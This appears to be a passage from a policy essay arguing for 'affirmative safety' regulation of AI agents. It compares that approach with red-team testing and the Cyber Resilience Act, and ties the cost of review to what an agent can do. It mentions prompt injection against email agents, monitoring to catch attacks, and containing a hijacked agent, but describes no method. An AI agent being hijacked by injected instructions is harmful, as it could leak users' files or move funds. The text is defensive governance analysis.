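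Under "affirmative safety", the developer must show before release that the risk is acceptable, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective. This is broader than a red-team requirement, which tests whether attackers succeed within a fixed budget, because the developer must present a complete argument, supported by evidence, about everything that could go wrong. For an email agent, the argument would cover prompt injections, flaws in the ordinary software, leaks by the company's staff, the limits on damage and the chance that monitoring would catch an attack. Meta could have had to explain why the titles of shared Muse chats appeared in public web addresses, which a test of injections might not cover.

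The Cyber Resilience Act requires a documented risk assessment and bars products whose remaining risks are too high. But for most products the manufacturer judges this itself, and authorities generally examine that judgement only after the product is on sale. Full affirmative safety would also require an outside body to accept the manufacturer's safety argument before the product goes on sale.

That body would need rare expertise, and a company with good writers might persuade it with a long document and little evidence. Since no test can prove that a model will resist every injection, a company with a convincing case would have to show that even a fully hijacked agent couldn't do much harm, for example because separate software prevents it from sending files to new addresses.

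For an agent that only summarises public web pages, such a process would cost more than it is worth, and liability is probably enough. Agents that read private mail also need the red-team requirement, since their worst failures are the least likely to reach a court. Affirmative safety makes most sense for agents that can move large sums or reset other people's passwords without approval, because a single flaw could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.
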